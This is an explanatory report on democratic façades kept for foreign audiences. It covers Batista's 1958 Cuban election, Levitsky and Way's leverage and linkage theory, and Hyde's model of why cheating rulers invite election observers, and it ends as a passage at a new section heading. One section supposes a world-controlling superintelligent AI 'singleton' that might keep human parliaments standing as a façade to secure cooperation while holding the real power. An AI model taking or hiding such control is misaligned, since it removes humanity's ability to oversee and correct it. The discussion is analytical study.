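# Democratic façades kept for foreign audiences, and whether a world-controlling AI would need one

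## What is a democratic façade, and who is it meant to convince?

A democratic façade is a set of elections, parliaments or constitutional rules that a government formally keeps while real power lies elsewhere. Such façades are common in undemocratic countries, and rulers often hope to impress foreign audiences with them, such as aid donors, lenders, foreign ministries and election observers. Cuba in 1958 is an early, well-documented case.

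In 1958, Cuba's dictator, Fulgencio Batista, was fighting Fidel Castro's guerrillas while losing his American backing. The United States spent the first half of the year reconsidering whether to keep shipping him arms, and later reappraised its support for him. The U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1958–1960, Cuba, Volume VI* (1991), a collection of diplomatic papers, documents both debates. Washington also wanted elections, and Batista scheduled them and announced that he would not run.

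The idea of inviting foreign witnesses came at least partly from the Americans. In February 1958, the ambassador wrote in the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Cuba to the Department of State* (1958) that he had suggested inviting the world press and asking the Organization of American States (OAS) for representatives, and that Batista was receptive. Officials in Washington liked the plan and replied, in the U.S. State Department's *Telegram from the Department of State to the Embassy in Cuba* (1958), that an immediate invitation to neutral observers might stem hostile coverage in the American press and encourage Cubans to take part. They warned that the OAS had been reluctant to supply observers, although the United Nations had done so, most recently in Costa Rica.

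By June Batista was promising more. He told the U.S. ambassador that he would invite the press, the UN and the OAS, and that in February 1959 he would hand over power to whoever won, as he had in 1944, according to a State Department telegram from the embassy (June 1958). He would not yet restore constitutional guarantees. A week before the vote, censorship was still in force, the armed forces held supreme power, and rebels had killed at least three government candidates, according to *Cuban Voting Set Amid Wide Curbs* (The New York Times, 1958). Two opposition candidates wanted OAS observers, one of them to make sure "that the votes are counted." The government forwarded a request to the UN.

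Susan Hyde's *The Pseudo-Democrat's Dilemma* (2011) reports that both organizations refused to come because they said they lacked the "facilities to supervise elections." A U.S. State Department *Editorial Note* records that on 3 November the American consulate in Santiago de Cuba doubted that even 5 percent of the city's electorate had voted, and that there were rumors that party caucuses had picked the provincial and local winners the day before. Batista's candidate, Andrés Rivero Agüero, won by a wide margin. Contemporaries widely dismissed the vote as a charade. The CIA's *The Cuban Political Dilemma* (1958), dated election day, forecast that the vote would probably do little to resolve the political impasse. Batista fled within two months and Castro took power.

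Batista may not have planned a sham from the start, although the word "charade" suggests he did. The ambassador left the February meeting impressed by his sincerity. A U.S. State Department telegram of 22 October 1958 records a conversation at the embassy twelve days before the poll, in which Carlos Márquez Sterling, an opposition candidate, said he expected an honest vote in three provinces and thought he would win if the whole election were honest. He also asked whether the United States would recognize him as president. The ambassador replied that, in his opinion, it would recognize any lawful candidate who won a free and open election. Only a foreign government could grant that recognition, and with no observers in the country, nobody neutral could have vouched for even an honest count.

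### Façades, weak democracies and open dictatorships

A democratic façade keeps up the appearance of democracy, but the vote does not decide who governs. A weak democracy may have slow courts, a timid press and dirty campaigns, but an incumbent who loses the vote still leaves office, so a badly run election alone does not make a façade. An open dictatorship drops most or all of the democratic appearance.

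In *Competitive Authoritarianism* (2010), the political scientists Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way define full authoritarianism as a system that leaves the opposition no viable legal route to executive power. Some fully authoritarian regimes are "closed," with no democratic institutions at the national level, and their examples are China, Cuba and Saudi Arabia. In "hegemonic" regimes, the institutions exist on paper but are "reduced to façade status in practice." Egypt, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan held elections of this kind after the Cold War. Repression, fraud and limits on candidates removed any uncertainty about the result, and opponents did not see voting as a way to win power.

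Hybrid regimes combine democratic institutions with authoritarian rule. The best-studied type is the competitive authoritarian regime, Levitsky and Way's term for one in which electoral competition is "real but unfair." Opposition parties campaign openly and sometimes win, but the incumbent abuses the state to gain an advantage. Kenya's president Daniel arap Moi said that politics "is not like football, deserving a level playing field." In Malaysia, Mahathir Mohamad imprisoned his chief rival, Anwar Ibrahim, on corruption and sodomy charges. Mexico's 1994 election was technically clean, but access to money and media was so unequal that one scholar compared it to a soccer match in which one side had eleven players plus the umpire and the other had six or seven. In Serbia in 2000, fraud accounted for roughly a tenth of the vote, which could change a result without making voting pointless.

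Levitsky and Way count 33 competitive authoritarian regimes in 1995, more than the number of full democracies in the developing and post-communist world. Current figures use a broader category, "electoral autocracies", which includes both hegemonic and competitive regimes. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 92 autocracies at the end of 2025, of which 35 are closed and 57 hold elections of some sort. These 57 electoral autocracies are the most common type of regime in the world and govern 3.8 billion people, nearly half of humanity. Because the category is so broad, 57 is an upper limit on the number of façades in the strict sense.

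Much of the research on foreign pressure, including the work on Western leverage and linkage, is about competitive authoritarian regimes, where the opposition can actually use the institutions and a ruler can lose the presidency in an election. A pure façade is much less risky for the ruler, so findings about why Mexico or Malaysia held real but unfair elections apply only in part to a ruler who lets nobody compete.

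Outsiders cannot always tell true democrats from pseudo-democrats, Hyde's term for leaders who hold elections but will cheat to keep power. Hyde does not try to sort every leader, because before an election it is often impossible. Kenneth Kaunda led Zambia from 1964 to 1991, for most of that time as an obvious autocrat, and then allowed a competitive election, lost it and left. Announcing an election proves little, since autocrats can hold rigged ones without much risk. A façade can work because of this uncertainty, and there would be less point in putting one up if every foreign government could see at once who really ruled.

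Constitutions, like elections, can serve as a democratic façade. In *Constitutions…in Dictatorships?*, the legal scholar Tom Ginsburg (2014) says an authoritarian constitution may serve as an operating manual for the government, a billboard for a policy, a blueprint for future goals, or window dressing. One clause can serve several of these functions. Under outside pressure to liberalize in 2005, Egypt's president Hosni Mubarak rewrote the article on presidential elections so that candidates could come only from parties at least five years old with 5 percent of the seats in each house of parliament. Only Mubarak's party qualified, although other legal parties received an exemption for the first election. The clause set the actual rules for elections, and Ginsburg says it also provided just enough "democratic veneer" to hold off further American pressure.

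But Mubarak refused to admit foreign observers to that same election, and Hyde notes that many outside groups took the refusal as a sign, before anyone had cast a ballot, that the vote would be a charade. Foreign audiences therefore had different standards, and a constitutional amendment that might satisfy a friendly government could fail to convince a monitoring group.

### Who is watching

Several foreign audiences can help or hurt a ruler. Foreign governments and the lenders they fund can give or refuse aid, arms, credit, trade terms, diplomatic recognition and membership in international organizations. Private investors can bring in money or withhold it. Election observers control none of these benefits, but the others may use their verdicts in deciding what to give. Foreign publics and their newspapers can give a ruler prestige or shame him, and can push their own governments to act,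 which is why the State Department was worrying about the American press in February 1958.

Election observers were a novelty when Batista asked for them. By 2006 they were monitoring more than 80 percent of the world's elections, and refusing to admit them had become suspicious.

At home, citizens can obey or protest. The ruling elite, meaning the party bosses, generals and businessmen a ruler depends on, can stay loyal or look for a new ruler. Officials can carry out orders promptly, slowly or not at all.

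A ruler may need to show these groups different things. A crushing victory looks like fraud to a foreign donor but may look like job security to a nervous bureaucrat. *Electoral Manipulation as Bureaucratic Control* (Gehlbach and Simpser 2015) presents a formal model in which manipulating an election persuades officials that the ruler is safely in power, so they work for him when they otherwise would not. On the political science site Good Authority, Gehlbach applied the idea to Moscow's mayoral race, in which the authorities let the anti-corruption campaigner Alexei Navalny run with little interference. The incumbent, Sergei Sobyanin, won, but in Gehlbach's reading he came out looking weaker to the city's officials, who would now be slower to obey. This is one expert's interpretation of one race, so it illustrates the model but does not test it.

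Citizens also care how an election is rigged. Political Violence at Glance's *How Incumbents Hide Behind the Law to Subvert Elections* discusses a survey on Russia in which respondents were markedly less willing to protest when the regime blocked opposition candidates than when it tampered with results on election day. Blocking candidates can pass as legal in a way that ballot stuffing cannot. A ruler who mainly fears protest at home therefore has a reason to avoid obvious fraud at polling stations, even if no foreigners are watching.

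Ginsburg asks how an obvious sham can produce any legitimacy, a puzzle that applies to all these audiences. Part of the answer, surely, is that they often don't need to believe the sham. A donor that wants to keep paying an ally may need only a formal ground for doing so, and an official deciding whether to obey needs to think only that the ruler will stay in power, not that the vote was fair.

### A ruler with no foreigners

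All of these governments share the planet with other governments. In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) uses the term "singleton" for the opposite situation, a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level." Its powers include preventing any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and controlling the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

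A singleton could be a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic, but the republic's elections would be real, so there would be no façade. This report considers a superintelligent machine so powerful that nobody could threaten it or thwart its plans. An AI that is still competing with governments or other AIs is not a singleton. Neither is a world government on Earth if there are independent space colonies or alien civilizations within reach.

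Put next to the history of façades, Bostrom's definition suggests a short argument:

1. Many democratic façades are kept up for foreigners.
2. A singleton has no foreigners.
3. So a singleton lacks that reason for keeping a façade.

The second step is nearly true by definition, since a ruler that an outside power could threaten would not be a singleton. But Bostrom allows that many singletons could exist in the universe, too far apart to affect one another. That leaves the strange but meaningful question of whether an AI might care about an audience it could never meet.

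The argument depends more on its first step, which is an empirical claim. If autocrats hold elections mostly for foreign rewards, a ruler with no foreigners to convince would lose most of the motive. But if foreign rewards explain only why autocrats invite observers and when they hold the vote, while the elections themselves serve to manage citizens, elites and officials, that ruler would lose little of it.

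Even if both steps hold, they rule out only one reason for a world-controlling AI to leave human institutions standing. It might still keep them to help secure people's cooperation, for as long as that cooperation was useful. It might also keep them without trying to convince anyone of anything. Bostrom imagines a machine singleton that is "virtually undetectable" in daily life, enforcing a few background conditions while its inhabitants go about their business. Parliaments could go on sitting in such a world without having the final say. They would then meet the definition of a façade, although the machine might have kept them simply because they did some of the governing.

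The State Department hoped Batista's invitation would quiet the American press and also bring Cubans to the polls, so it was already meant for both a foreign and a domestic audience.

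## How do leverage and linkage push rulers to hold elections?

Batista depended on the United States for arms, and the US government wanted him to hold an election. After the Cold War, many more rulers depended on foreign governments that wanted elections. The Soviet Union stopped funding its client states, the United States lost much of its reason to fund anti-communist ones, and in 1990 the United States, Britain and France announced that they would tie future aid to democracy and human rights. Tanzania's Julius Nyerere argued for liberalizing with a proverb: "When you see your neighbor being shaved, you should wet your beard." The number of sub-Saharan African countries where the law allowed only one party fell from 29 in 1989 to zero by 1994.

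Levitsky and Way ask why some of the regimes in this wave of new elections became democracies while most did not. Part of their answer is that "Western pressure" covers two different things, leverage and linkage. Western leverage is how vulnerable a government is to pressure from the United States, the European Union and the bodies they lead. Linkage is the density of a country's economic, political, social and media ties to the West. They drew this distinction in two articles, *International Linkage and Democratization* (2005) and *Linkage versus Leverage* (2006), before applying it to 35 countries in the 2010 book.

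### Leverage

Leverage in this sense exists whether or not anybody uses it. A small state that lives on aid has little to bargain with and a lot to lose, even in years when no donor complains. In a 2006 conference draft of the book, Levitsky and Way spell out how they score it, using figures for 1990–95. The rules are crude but clear:

- Leverage is low if the country had an economy of more than $100 billion, produced at least a million barrels of oil a day, or had nuclear weapons.
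- It is medium if none of that applied but the country had an economy of $50 to $100 billion, produced at least 200,000 barrels a day, mattered to a major Western security concern such as a regional war, or had a black knight.
- Otherwise it is high.

Russia meets three of these criteria, any one of which would put it in the low-leverage group. Mexico and Taiwan are the only other countries in that group, and 26 of the 35 have high leverage.

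Competing Western interests give an autocrat something to bargain with. Saudi Arabia has oil and Egypt has its strategic position, so both governments could present their own survival as the best protection for what the West wanted. In the same way, according to the conference paper *Linkage & Leverage*, Western allies under communist threat had earlier escaped international scrutiny because of that threat.

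A black knight is an outside power whose support shields a government from Western pressure. A country counts as having one if foreign assistance exceeds 1 percent of its GDP and more than half of its bilateral aid comes from China, France, Japan or Russia. Only Belarus, backed by Russia, and Cameroon and Gabon, backed by France, meet this test. The EU and the United States were "the only game in town" in Eastern Europe and the Americas, where governments had no rival power to turn to.

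Leverage works on a ruler roughly like this:

1. He cancels an election, closes parliament or refuses to legalize other parties.
2. Western governments cut aid, impose sanctions or threaten to.
3. The treasury runs short, and he can no longer hand out favors or pay soldiers, police and civil servants.
4. The people who would have to keep him in power stop obeying, or look for somebody else to obey.
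5. Foreseeing this, he holds the election.

The threat of an aid cut can be enough, since a ruler who foresees its effects may hold elections before it happens. There is decent evidence that running out of money makes a ruler less able to repress protests. In Benin, Malawi and Georgia, unpaid security forces would not put down protests, though aid cuts were only one of several reasons those governments had run out of money.

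The list ends at the election because Western governments usually stopped there too. A coup or a cancelled vote is easy to see and punish. It is much harder to keep proving from abroad that the state broadcaster ignores the opposition or that tax inspectors visit only the opposition's donors. Outside the EU's candidate countries, nobody had the means to check. In the mid-1990s the governments of Armenia, Georgia, Kenya, Mozambique, Peru, Tanzania and Zambia all faced little outside pressure once they had held elections. Georgia's president, Eduard Shevardnadze, expected the West to complain about fraud for a few days, after which "they will calm down and life will go on as usual." He fell in 2003 after a stolen election, but mainly because his police had gone three months without pay and he could no longer order repression.

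The studies that Levitsky and Way cite suggest that such pressure achieved very little beyond the vote itself. Crawford (2001) found that political conditions on aid contributed significantly to democratization in only 2 of 29 cases in the 1990s. Bratton and van de Walle (1997) found no positive relationship between such conditions and democratization in sub-Saharan Africa, where leverage is greatest.

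In their 2006 draft, Levitsky and Way wrote that leverage was "at times sufficient to force transitions from closed to competitive authoritarianism" but rarely enough to bring democracy. They had already called diplomatic pressure and aid conditions "rarely sufficient" by themselves. By 2010 they argued that the post-Cold War world had raised the minimum standard for an acceptable regime, and that "the new standard was multiparty elections, not democracy."

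### Linkage

Levitsky and Way distinguish six kinds of linkage to the West. Economic linkage is trade, investment and credit. Intergovernmental linkage is alliances, treaties and shared memberships. Technocratic linkage is the share of the elite who studied in the West or worked for bodies like the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Social linkage is migrants, tourists and diasporas. Informational linkage is foreign media and the internet. Civic linkage is foreign-backed charities, churches and party networks. These ties mostly follow from geography, since people in a country near the United States or the EU trade with it, travel or move there, and watch its television.

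The draft's appendix measures linkage using trade with the United States and the EU as a share of GDP, travel and migration to them relative to population, access to cable and the internet, and membership of the Organization of American States (OAS) or a prospect of joining the EU. It grades each component on a five-point scale against all non-Western countries and adds up the grades. Guyana scores highest, at 0.94, and Ethiopia lowest, at 0.00. Nine countries count as high (0.69 or more), seven as medium and nineteen as low.

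Dense ties make abuses more likely to become news abroad. The American media hardly noticed when rulers stole elections in Armenia, Cameroon and Gabon in the 1990s, but they widely covered fraud in two Mexican governors' races in 1991. Scrutiny of Central Europe was so close that Slovakia's government was once rebuked for breaking informal norms about seats on parliamentary committees. Publicity also leads to action more often where ties are dense, because exiles, campaigners and legislators with affected constituents demand it. Haitian refugee groups and the Congressional Black Caucus, for instance, helped push the Clinton administration to act against Haiti's military rulers.

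Foreign ties also give people inside the country something to lose, and a ruler finds it harder to ignore them than to ignore foreign diplomats. In the Dominican Republic in the early 1990s, business leaders opposed a coup during a severe crisis because they feared for tourism and for relations with the United States. When Peru's president, Alberto Fujimori, shut down Congress in 1992, his technocrats and business allies persuaded him to drop plans for outright dictatorship and call early elections, because Peru was trying to get back into international finance.

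Foreign ties also give the opposition money, protection and a selling point. In Serbia, American and European funds paid for independent media, activists' salaries and an enormous get-out-the-vote campaign. Mexico's army could have destroyed the Zapatista rebels in the south, but thousands of foreign observers and reporters were there. An opposition with friends in Western capitals can also promise voters what the incumbent can't, such as EU membership or the end of an embargo. If it wins, it has reasons to behave democratically, because it made those promises and the people who watched its predecessor will be watching it too.

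In summary, leverage gets elections held, while linkage makes it hard to keep them empty. Levitsky and Way come close to saying this. They write that outsiders monitor little besides elections and large-scale abuses when linkage is low, but that with high linkage the scrutiny covers "the full package of democracy" and continues between votes. The summary holds only for competitive authoritarian regimes, though, whose elections were never quite empty.

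Leverage over Mexico was low because the country was too big to push around, but its governing elite cared a great deal about its reputation in the United States. The ruling party therefore built credible electoral institutions and held back from using force. This worked well while the opposition was weak, but when the opposition grew strong, the government was, as the authors put it, "trapped by their efforts to maintain international credibility." Ghana had few Western ties, but its president, Jerry Rawlings, similarly prized his standing as a model reformer, so he strengthened the courts and the electoral system. He won credible elections in 1992 and 1996, and his party lost one in 2000.

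Levitsky and Way argue that because outsiders could spot censorship laws and party bans, autocrats moved to methods that were harder to see, like libel suits, selective tax audits, bought television stations and hired thugs. The thugs, such as Kenya's "ethnic warriors" and Romania's gangs of miners, had no formal connection to the security forces. Rulers would have had less reason to hide repression if foreign opinion hadn't mattered, though deniability is also useful at home.

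### Thirty-five regimes

Levitsky and Way's 2010 book covers every regime that was or became competitive authoritarian between 1990 and 1995, and follows each through 2008. It excludes closed and hegemonic regimes, as well as countries where generals, clerics or kings limited what elected politicians could do. Fifteen of the 35 regimes democratized. In ten, autocrats fell but their successors also ruled undemocratically, which Levitsky and Way call unstable authoritarianism. In the other ten, the autocrats or their chosen heirs stayed in power. Nineteen of the 35 remained competitive authoritarian for 15 years or longer, so unfair elections were not just a stage on the way to fair ones.

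Does leverage or linkage predict which regimes democratized? The 2006 draft prints a score for every country, with outcomes as of 2007, when the count of democracies stood at 14. Sorting the countries by both scores gives this:

| Democracies by 2007 | High leverage | Medium or low leverage | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| High linkage | 5 of 6 | 3 of 3 | 8 of 9 |
| Medium linkage | 1 of 3 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 7 |
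| Low linkage | 4 of 17 | 0 of 2 | 4 of 19 |
| All | 10 of 26 | 4 of 9 | 14 of 35 |

Leverage alone did not predict democratization. The regimes most exposed to Western pressure democratized slightly less often than the rest. Linkage made a big difference, and Macedonia, the only high-linkage regime counted as a failure, had become democratic by the time of the book. All 17 regimes with high leverage and low linkage held multiparty elections, but in 13 of them the elections did not produce democracy.

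Where linkage was low, the outcome depended mainly on the regime's organizational power. This score combines the reach and cohesion (whether people follow orders when it is risky) of the ruling party and the security apparatus, with a bonus if the state controls the economy. Among regimes with high organizational power, incumbents survived all 13 severe economic crises and all 13 major protest movements in the data. Where it was low, protesters brought down seven of nine governments. Leverage tended to decide the outcome only if a regime had both few Western ties and a weak organization. Such a regime was likely to fall if the West could hurt it and to survive if the West couldn't.

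Together, the three variables correctly predict 27 of the 35 outcomes in the draft. The authors consider five of the eight misses near ones. Benin, Mali and Ukraine had the instability the theory predicts, but it happened to bring democrats to power. Peru and Serbia democratized with linkage scores just under the cut-off. The explanation for Peru and Serbia is weaker than it sounds, because a cut-off low enough to include them (0.59 and 0.66) would also include Albania (0.63) and Haiti (0.66), which did not democratize, so the number of misses would stay the same. But this also means that the theory's success does not depend on the exact cut-off, as the authors say.

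27 out of 35 is good but should be set against a lazy guess. Betting that no regime at all would democratize would have been right 21 times by 2007. Betting on high linkage alone would have been right 28 times. (This is the easier bet, because it ignores the difference between stable and unstable authoritarianism.)

Every country in the study already held elections, so the data cannot show whether leverage causes them. The timing suggests that it might, since dozens of closed regimes opened up within a few years of the Cold War's end, including almost all of Africa's aid-dependent states. But those years also brought bankrupt treasuries, the loss of superpower patrons, and what one scholar quoted in the study calls an "almost universal wish to imitate" the West. Some rulers probably held elections because donors insisted, and others because they lacked the money and backing to rule without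 them. The timing alone does not show which.

### Same elections, different endings

Comparing three poor, rural countries that came out of civil wars around 1990 gives a better test than the table. In Nicaragua, Cambodia and Mozambique, Soviet-backed governments had fought American-backed insurgents, and all three wars ended in settlements that included internationally supervised elections. Leverage was very high in each country, and the ruling parties were cohesive. Nicaragua, where linkage was high, held a very clean vote in 1990, and the ruling Sandinistas lost and left office. In Cambodia, the ruling party came second in 1993 but stayed in power, which it consolidated with a coup in 1997. Mozambique's ruling party narrowly survived. Foreign attention to Cambodia and Mozambique faded in the later 1990s, and the incumbents strengthened their hold on power.

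This fits the theory well, except that "ties" is a poor description of so much coercion. The United States had been running a war and a trade embargo against Nicaragua, and voters had good reason to think that both would end if the opposition won.

The draft gives Slovakia under Prime Minister Vladimír Mečiar and Belarus under President Alyaksandr Lukashenka the same score for organizational power, which makes them a cleaner pair in one respect. Neither ruler was short of such power, but Slovakia's linkage score is 0.91 and Belarus's is 0.28.

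Mečiar's regime counts as competitive authoritarian from 1993 to 1998 because he abused the media and harassed the opposition in parliament. This was mild by international standards, and Levitsky and Way remark that the West treated him as a rogue while it accepted and even embraced more repressive governments in Ethiopia and Zambia. But Slovaks wanted to join the EU, and most voters and politicians saw Mečiar as the obstacle. Some of his allies defected, and European party networks helped a weak and fragmented opposition work together. His party still won the most votes in the 1998 election, but other Slovak politicians calculated that they were better off not governing with it, and he lost power without any foreign government removing him.

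Belarus held a competitive election in 1994, and the incumbent, Vyacheslav Kebich, lost to Lukashenka, partly because Russia divided its support between them. The theory fails here, since a black knight should have kept the incumbent safe, and Levitsky and Way sensibly conclude that black knights can be unreliable. Russian help then became steadier. In 1996 the constitutional court stopped parliament's attempt to impeach Lukashenka, and he then stripped both bodies of power and imposed a new constitution. He kept much of the economy in state hands, which made open opposition ruinous. According to Levitsky and Way, he stole a vote in 2004 and survived it, and his police broke up large protests in 2006. They date the end of real competition to 1999. Elections continued after that, but they were close to a façade.

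The theory attributes the difference between Slovakia and Belarus to linkage, which is the most likely explanation. *Linkage, Leverage, and the Post-Communist Divide*, by Way and Levitsky, extends this explanation to the whole region. It traces the gap between a fairly democratic Central and Southeastern Europe and an autocratic former Soviet Union partly to their different international environments. But Slovakia and Belarus differed in more than their ties. The EU offered membership to Slovakia but not to Belarus, which, unlike Slovakia, had a protector.

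### Doubts

*External Influence and Democratization* (2014), a *Journal of Democracy* article about Russian and European influence in Ukraine and Belarus, finds the leverage-linkage theory insufficient because it overlooks "gatekeeper elites," local power-holders who can strengthen or weaken their country's ties with a given outside power. If this is right, low linkage in Belarus is partly Lukashenka's doing, and the theory has some of its causation backwards, because a ruler who wants to keep his elections empty can first get rid of the people who would make them competitive.

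Levitsky and Way take nearly the opposite view of where ties come from. With a partial exception for EU enlargement, they see linkage as a product of geography, economic development, colonial history and old alliances, and hard for any one leader to change. Each view has some support. Belarus now borders the EU, so distance can't fully explain its case. But Mečiar, who was on poor terms with Brussels, failed in five years to loosen Slovakia's ties enough to stay in power. Gatekeeping is probably easiest where ties run through a few state offices and hardest where they run through thousands of firms and families.

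Europe also fits the theory poorly. The theory lists France among the black knights that shield autocrats from the West, yet France is a leading member of the EU and was one of the three governments that promised in 1990 to make aid depend on democracy. Western governments did not share one policy, least of all in France's former colonies. The prospect of EU membership counts toward a country's linkage score, but it is also the biggest reward Western governments have ever offered for democratic conduct. A skeptic could say that linkage looks strong in Eastern Europe because the index partly measures leverage.

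Levitsky and Way argue that EU conditions worked largely because dense ties made the monitoring close and the domestic audience attentive. They add that linkage went with democracy in Mexico and Taiwan, where the EU was not involved and the West had little leverage, though they concede that a strong opposition was arguably necessary in both places. Eight of the nine high-linkage countries are in Eastern Europe or the Americas, so it is hard to separate the effect of linkage from that of being next door to the EU or the United States in this sample. Wealth is easier to rule out as the explanation. Among low- and middle-income countries, seven of the eight with high linkage had democratized by 2007, compared with six of the 26 with less.

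Levitsky and Way also scored the countries themselves, knowing how each case had turned out. They admit that the coding is subjective, but they publish their criteria and scores for anybody to check. They also argue that the obvious alternative, the ratings of political freedom published by the American organization Freedom House, is worse, because it gave Mexico the same score in 1979, when it was plainly authoritarian, as in 1999, when it was arguably a democracy. To avoid circular reasoning, they judge how cohesive a regime was mainly from its record before 1990, not from whether it survived afterwards.

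The evidence has some gaps. The 2006 draft names Russia as a backer of the governments of Armenia and Ukraine, yet the scoring lists no black knight for either country. Two of the six kinds of linkage, technocratic and civic, have no measure of their own, although much of the argument about local elites and oppositions depends on them. The data on internet and cable access run through 2000, by which time several of the countries had already democratized. Freer countries tend to get connected faster, so high access may partly result from democratization. Macedonia changed from a failure to a success based on about one year, because a regime could count as democratic if it was democratic at the end of 2008. The draft warned that the new democracies in Benin, Mali and Ukraine were among the most likely to slip back.

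Foreign ties can also help autocrats, and a ruler with several foreign audiences can appeal to the least demanding one. A theory about ties to the West is not designed to capture this. Tansey's *Linkage Politics and Democratic Regressions* examines the role of international linkages in democratic breakdown, and *Promoting Authoritarianism Abroad* describes mechanisms by which foreign assistance can change a regime's type. Levitsky and Way themselves note that the Malaysian government's attention to opinion in the Muslim world blunted Western criticism, as did Soviet-era ties in Belarus and Ukraine.

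They also expect linkage to favor democracy only in "periods of Western liberal hegemony." They do not think ties to the West had this effect during the Cold War, when Batista had many of them. They returned to the subject in 2020, when Western dominance was much reduced.

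## Why would a ruler who means to cheat invite foreign observers?

Vladimir Putin, Robert Mugabe, Alberto Fujimori, Slobodan Milošević and Alyaksandr Lukashenka all sought reputable election observers, and critics abroad later condemned all five for fraud. They could have kept the observers out, because observers need credentials to enter polling stations and counting centers, and the host government can withhold them. An autocrat who holds elections mainly to please foreigners would seem to have good reason to do so. In her book, Hyde tries to explain why these five sought observers anyway.

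The practice began with a democrat. Costa Rica's president, José Figueres, asked the UN and the OAS to observe his country's election in early 1958, some months before Batista did, because he wanted it to be an example to the Americas. Despite what the State Department believed, Hyde found no record of a formal mission, though three people whom the UN had suggested may have gone. Costa Rica got its observers in February 1962, and scholars usually count that as the first observed election in a sovereign state. (The wartime Allies had sent 1,155 observers to Greece in 1946, but later missions did not treat that as a precedent.)

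Hyde's data cover 1,759 elections in 157 states between 1960 and 2006. Until the early 1970s, observers attended fewer than five elections a year, and most missions consisted of one or two people who spent polling day in the capital and rarely criticized anything. They attended none from 1973 to 1976. Observation became more common in Latin America in the late 1970s and increased sharply in Africa and Eastern Europe around 1990. By 2006, observers attended 80 percent of elections.

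Before 1989, nearly all the governments that invited observers were American allies. The one Soviet ally was Nicaragua, which had changed sides during the Cold War. This makes sense if governments were hoping for a reward, since the United States was not going to reward a Soviet ally for a clean election. After 1989, Albania, Angola, Bulgaria and Mongolia also invited observers. The first governments to invite observers were more democratic than the average developing country, but the gap closed as more autocrats did the same.

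Political scientists often trace a new international custom to campaigners who pushed for it, as with the ban on landmines, and Judith Kelley explains election observation this way. Hyde argues that the campaigners came too late to explain it, because governments were already asking for observers. The UN turned down many invitations from the 1950s until 1990 because it thought that observing would interfere in its members' affairs, and even Jimmy Carter, who later became a famous observer, was reluctant at first. Hyde's argument is convincing for the early decades but less so for the 1990s, when Western donors often required an observed election after a coup, and opposition parties also demanded observers, as they did in Zambia in 1990.

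Hyde explains why governments invited observers by borrowing from the economist George Akerlof's account of the used-car market. Sellers know whether their cars are good but buyers don't, so buyers offer a price that allows for the risk of getting a bad one. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, which leaves mostly bad cars on the market. An honest government in a country with a bad record has the same problem as the owner of a good car. It wants what Hyde calls democracy-contingent benefits, meaning the aid, investment, membership or prestige that outsiders give only to governments they accept as democratic or democratizing. But a cheat will make the same promises, so the honest government has to do something that would be riskier for a cheat. Inviting observers is one such step, because an honest ruler has little to hide from them.

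### The invitation game

Hyde's appendix turns this into a game:

1. A ruler is either a true democrat, who never cheats, or a pseudo-democrat, who always does. Foreign governments can't tell which, and they think a cheat is more likely.
2. The ruler decides whether to invite observers. Inviting them costs him Y, the "sovereignty cost," which depends on how much his citizens resent foreign meddling.
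3. A cheat has to pay for his fraud. It costs him c(0) without observers and a larger amount, c(1), with them, because he has to hide it.
4. The country votes. An honest ruler wins with probability p, and a cheat wins with a higher probability, q.
5. If the ruler wins in front of observers, they publish a verdict. They never accuse an honest ruler, and they catch a cheat with probability r.
6. Foreign governments accept a winner who has a clean report and reject any other. Every winner gets B, the salary and prestige of office at home. An accepted winner also gets A, the democracy-contingent benefits.

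An honest ruler who invites observers can expect p(B + A) − Y, and one who doesn't can expect pB. He should therefore invite them if

A > Y / p

A cheat collects A only if he wins and the observers miss the fraud. If he invites them, he can expect q(B + (1 − r)A) − Y − c(1). If he keeps them out, he can expect qB − c(0). He should invite them if

A > (Y + c(1) − c(0)) / (q(1 − r))

Suppose that Y is 1 and that observers add 2 to the cost of cheating. Suppose also that an honest ruler wins half the time, a cheat wins 90 percent of the time, and observers catch a quarter of cheats. The honest ruler then needs a reward of more than 1 / 0.5, or 2, and the cheat needs more than 3 / 0.675, or about 4.4.

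| Foreign reward (A) | Honest ruler's gain from inviting | Cheat's gain from inviting | Who invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | −3.00 | Nobody |
| 1 | −0.50 | −2.33 | Nobody |
| 3 | +0.50 | −0.98 | The honest ruler |
| 6 | +2.00 | +1.05 | Both |

When the reward is 3, an invitation proves that the ruler is honest. When it is 6, cheats invite observers too, which is roughly Hyde's account of what happened after the Cold War, when Western governments cared more about democracy.

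By then it was hard to refuse observers. If every honest ruler invites them, keeping them out is almost an admission of cheating. President Obama explained his doubts about Iran's disputed 2009 election partly by saying that "we didn't have international observers on the ground." In the game, a ruler who refuses observers loses only the chance of A, and one they catch loses only Y and the extra expense of hiding the fraud. Real rulers have also lost things they already had, such as aid, as Hyde shows for Haiti and Togo. A is therefore best understood as the whole difference between how foreigners treat a ruler they have approved and how they treat one they haven't.

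Without a foreign reward, no ruler in the game invites observers, not even an honest one. He gains nothing by proving his honesty to foreigners, and the invitation still annoys people at home. The election still goes ahead, and the winner still receives B. Hyde assumes that elections take place, so the game explains why a ruler lets foreigners watch one but doesn't show whether he would hold one without them.

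The value of office, B, drops out of both formulas because Hyde assumes that a cheat facing observers spends whatever it takes to keep his chance of winning at q. If observers instead cut that chance from 90 to 80 percent, and office is worth 10, the cheat needs a foreign reward of about 6.7 to invite them, so a reward of 6 would no longer be enough. The more a ruler values office, the more he stands to lose by inviting observers who actually stop fraud.

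The last row of the table also depends on foreign governments being fairly trusting. In this example an honest ruler wins with a clean report 50 percent of the time, and a cheat does so 67.5 percent of the time. Most rulers in the example are cheats, and if both types invite observers, a clean win makes it even more likely that the ruler is one. Governments that want to reward only democrats should therefore ignore the report, but in the appendix they accept it. A clean report is useful only if observers catch enough cheats. If 45 percent of rulers are honest and observers catch 60 percent of cheats, a clean win points to an honest ruler, but a cheat will then invite observers only if the reward is more than 8.3.

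Rulers who cheat can keep benefiting from observers only if foreign governments are easily satisfied, or if the reward is large and the rulers are skilled at cheating. Some governments probably were easily satisfied, at least with their allies, while others paid for better observers.

### Armenia and Indonesia

The theory holds only if observers make cheating harder or riskier. Comparing countries that invite observers with countries that don't can't show this, because rulers who expect a clean election may be more willing to invite them. Hyde therefore compared places within a single election that observers had visited with places they hadn't.

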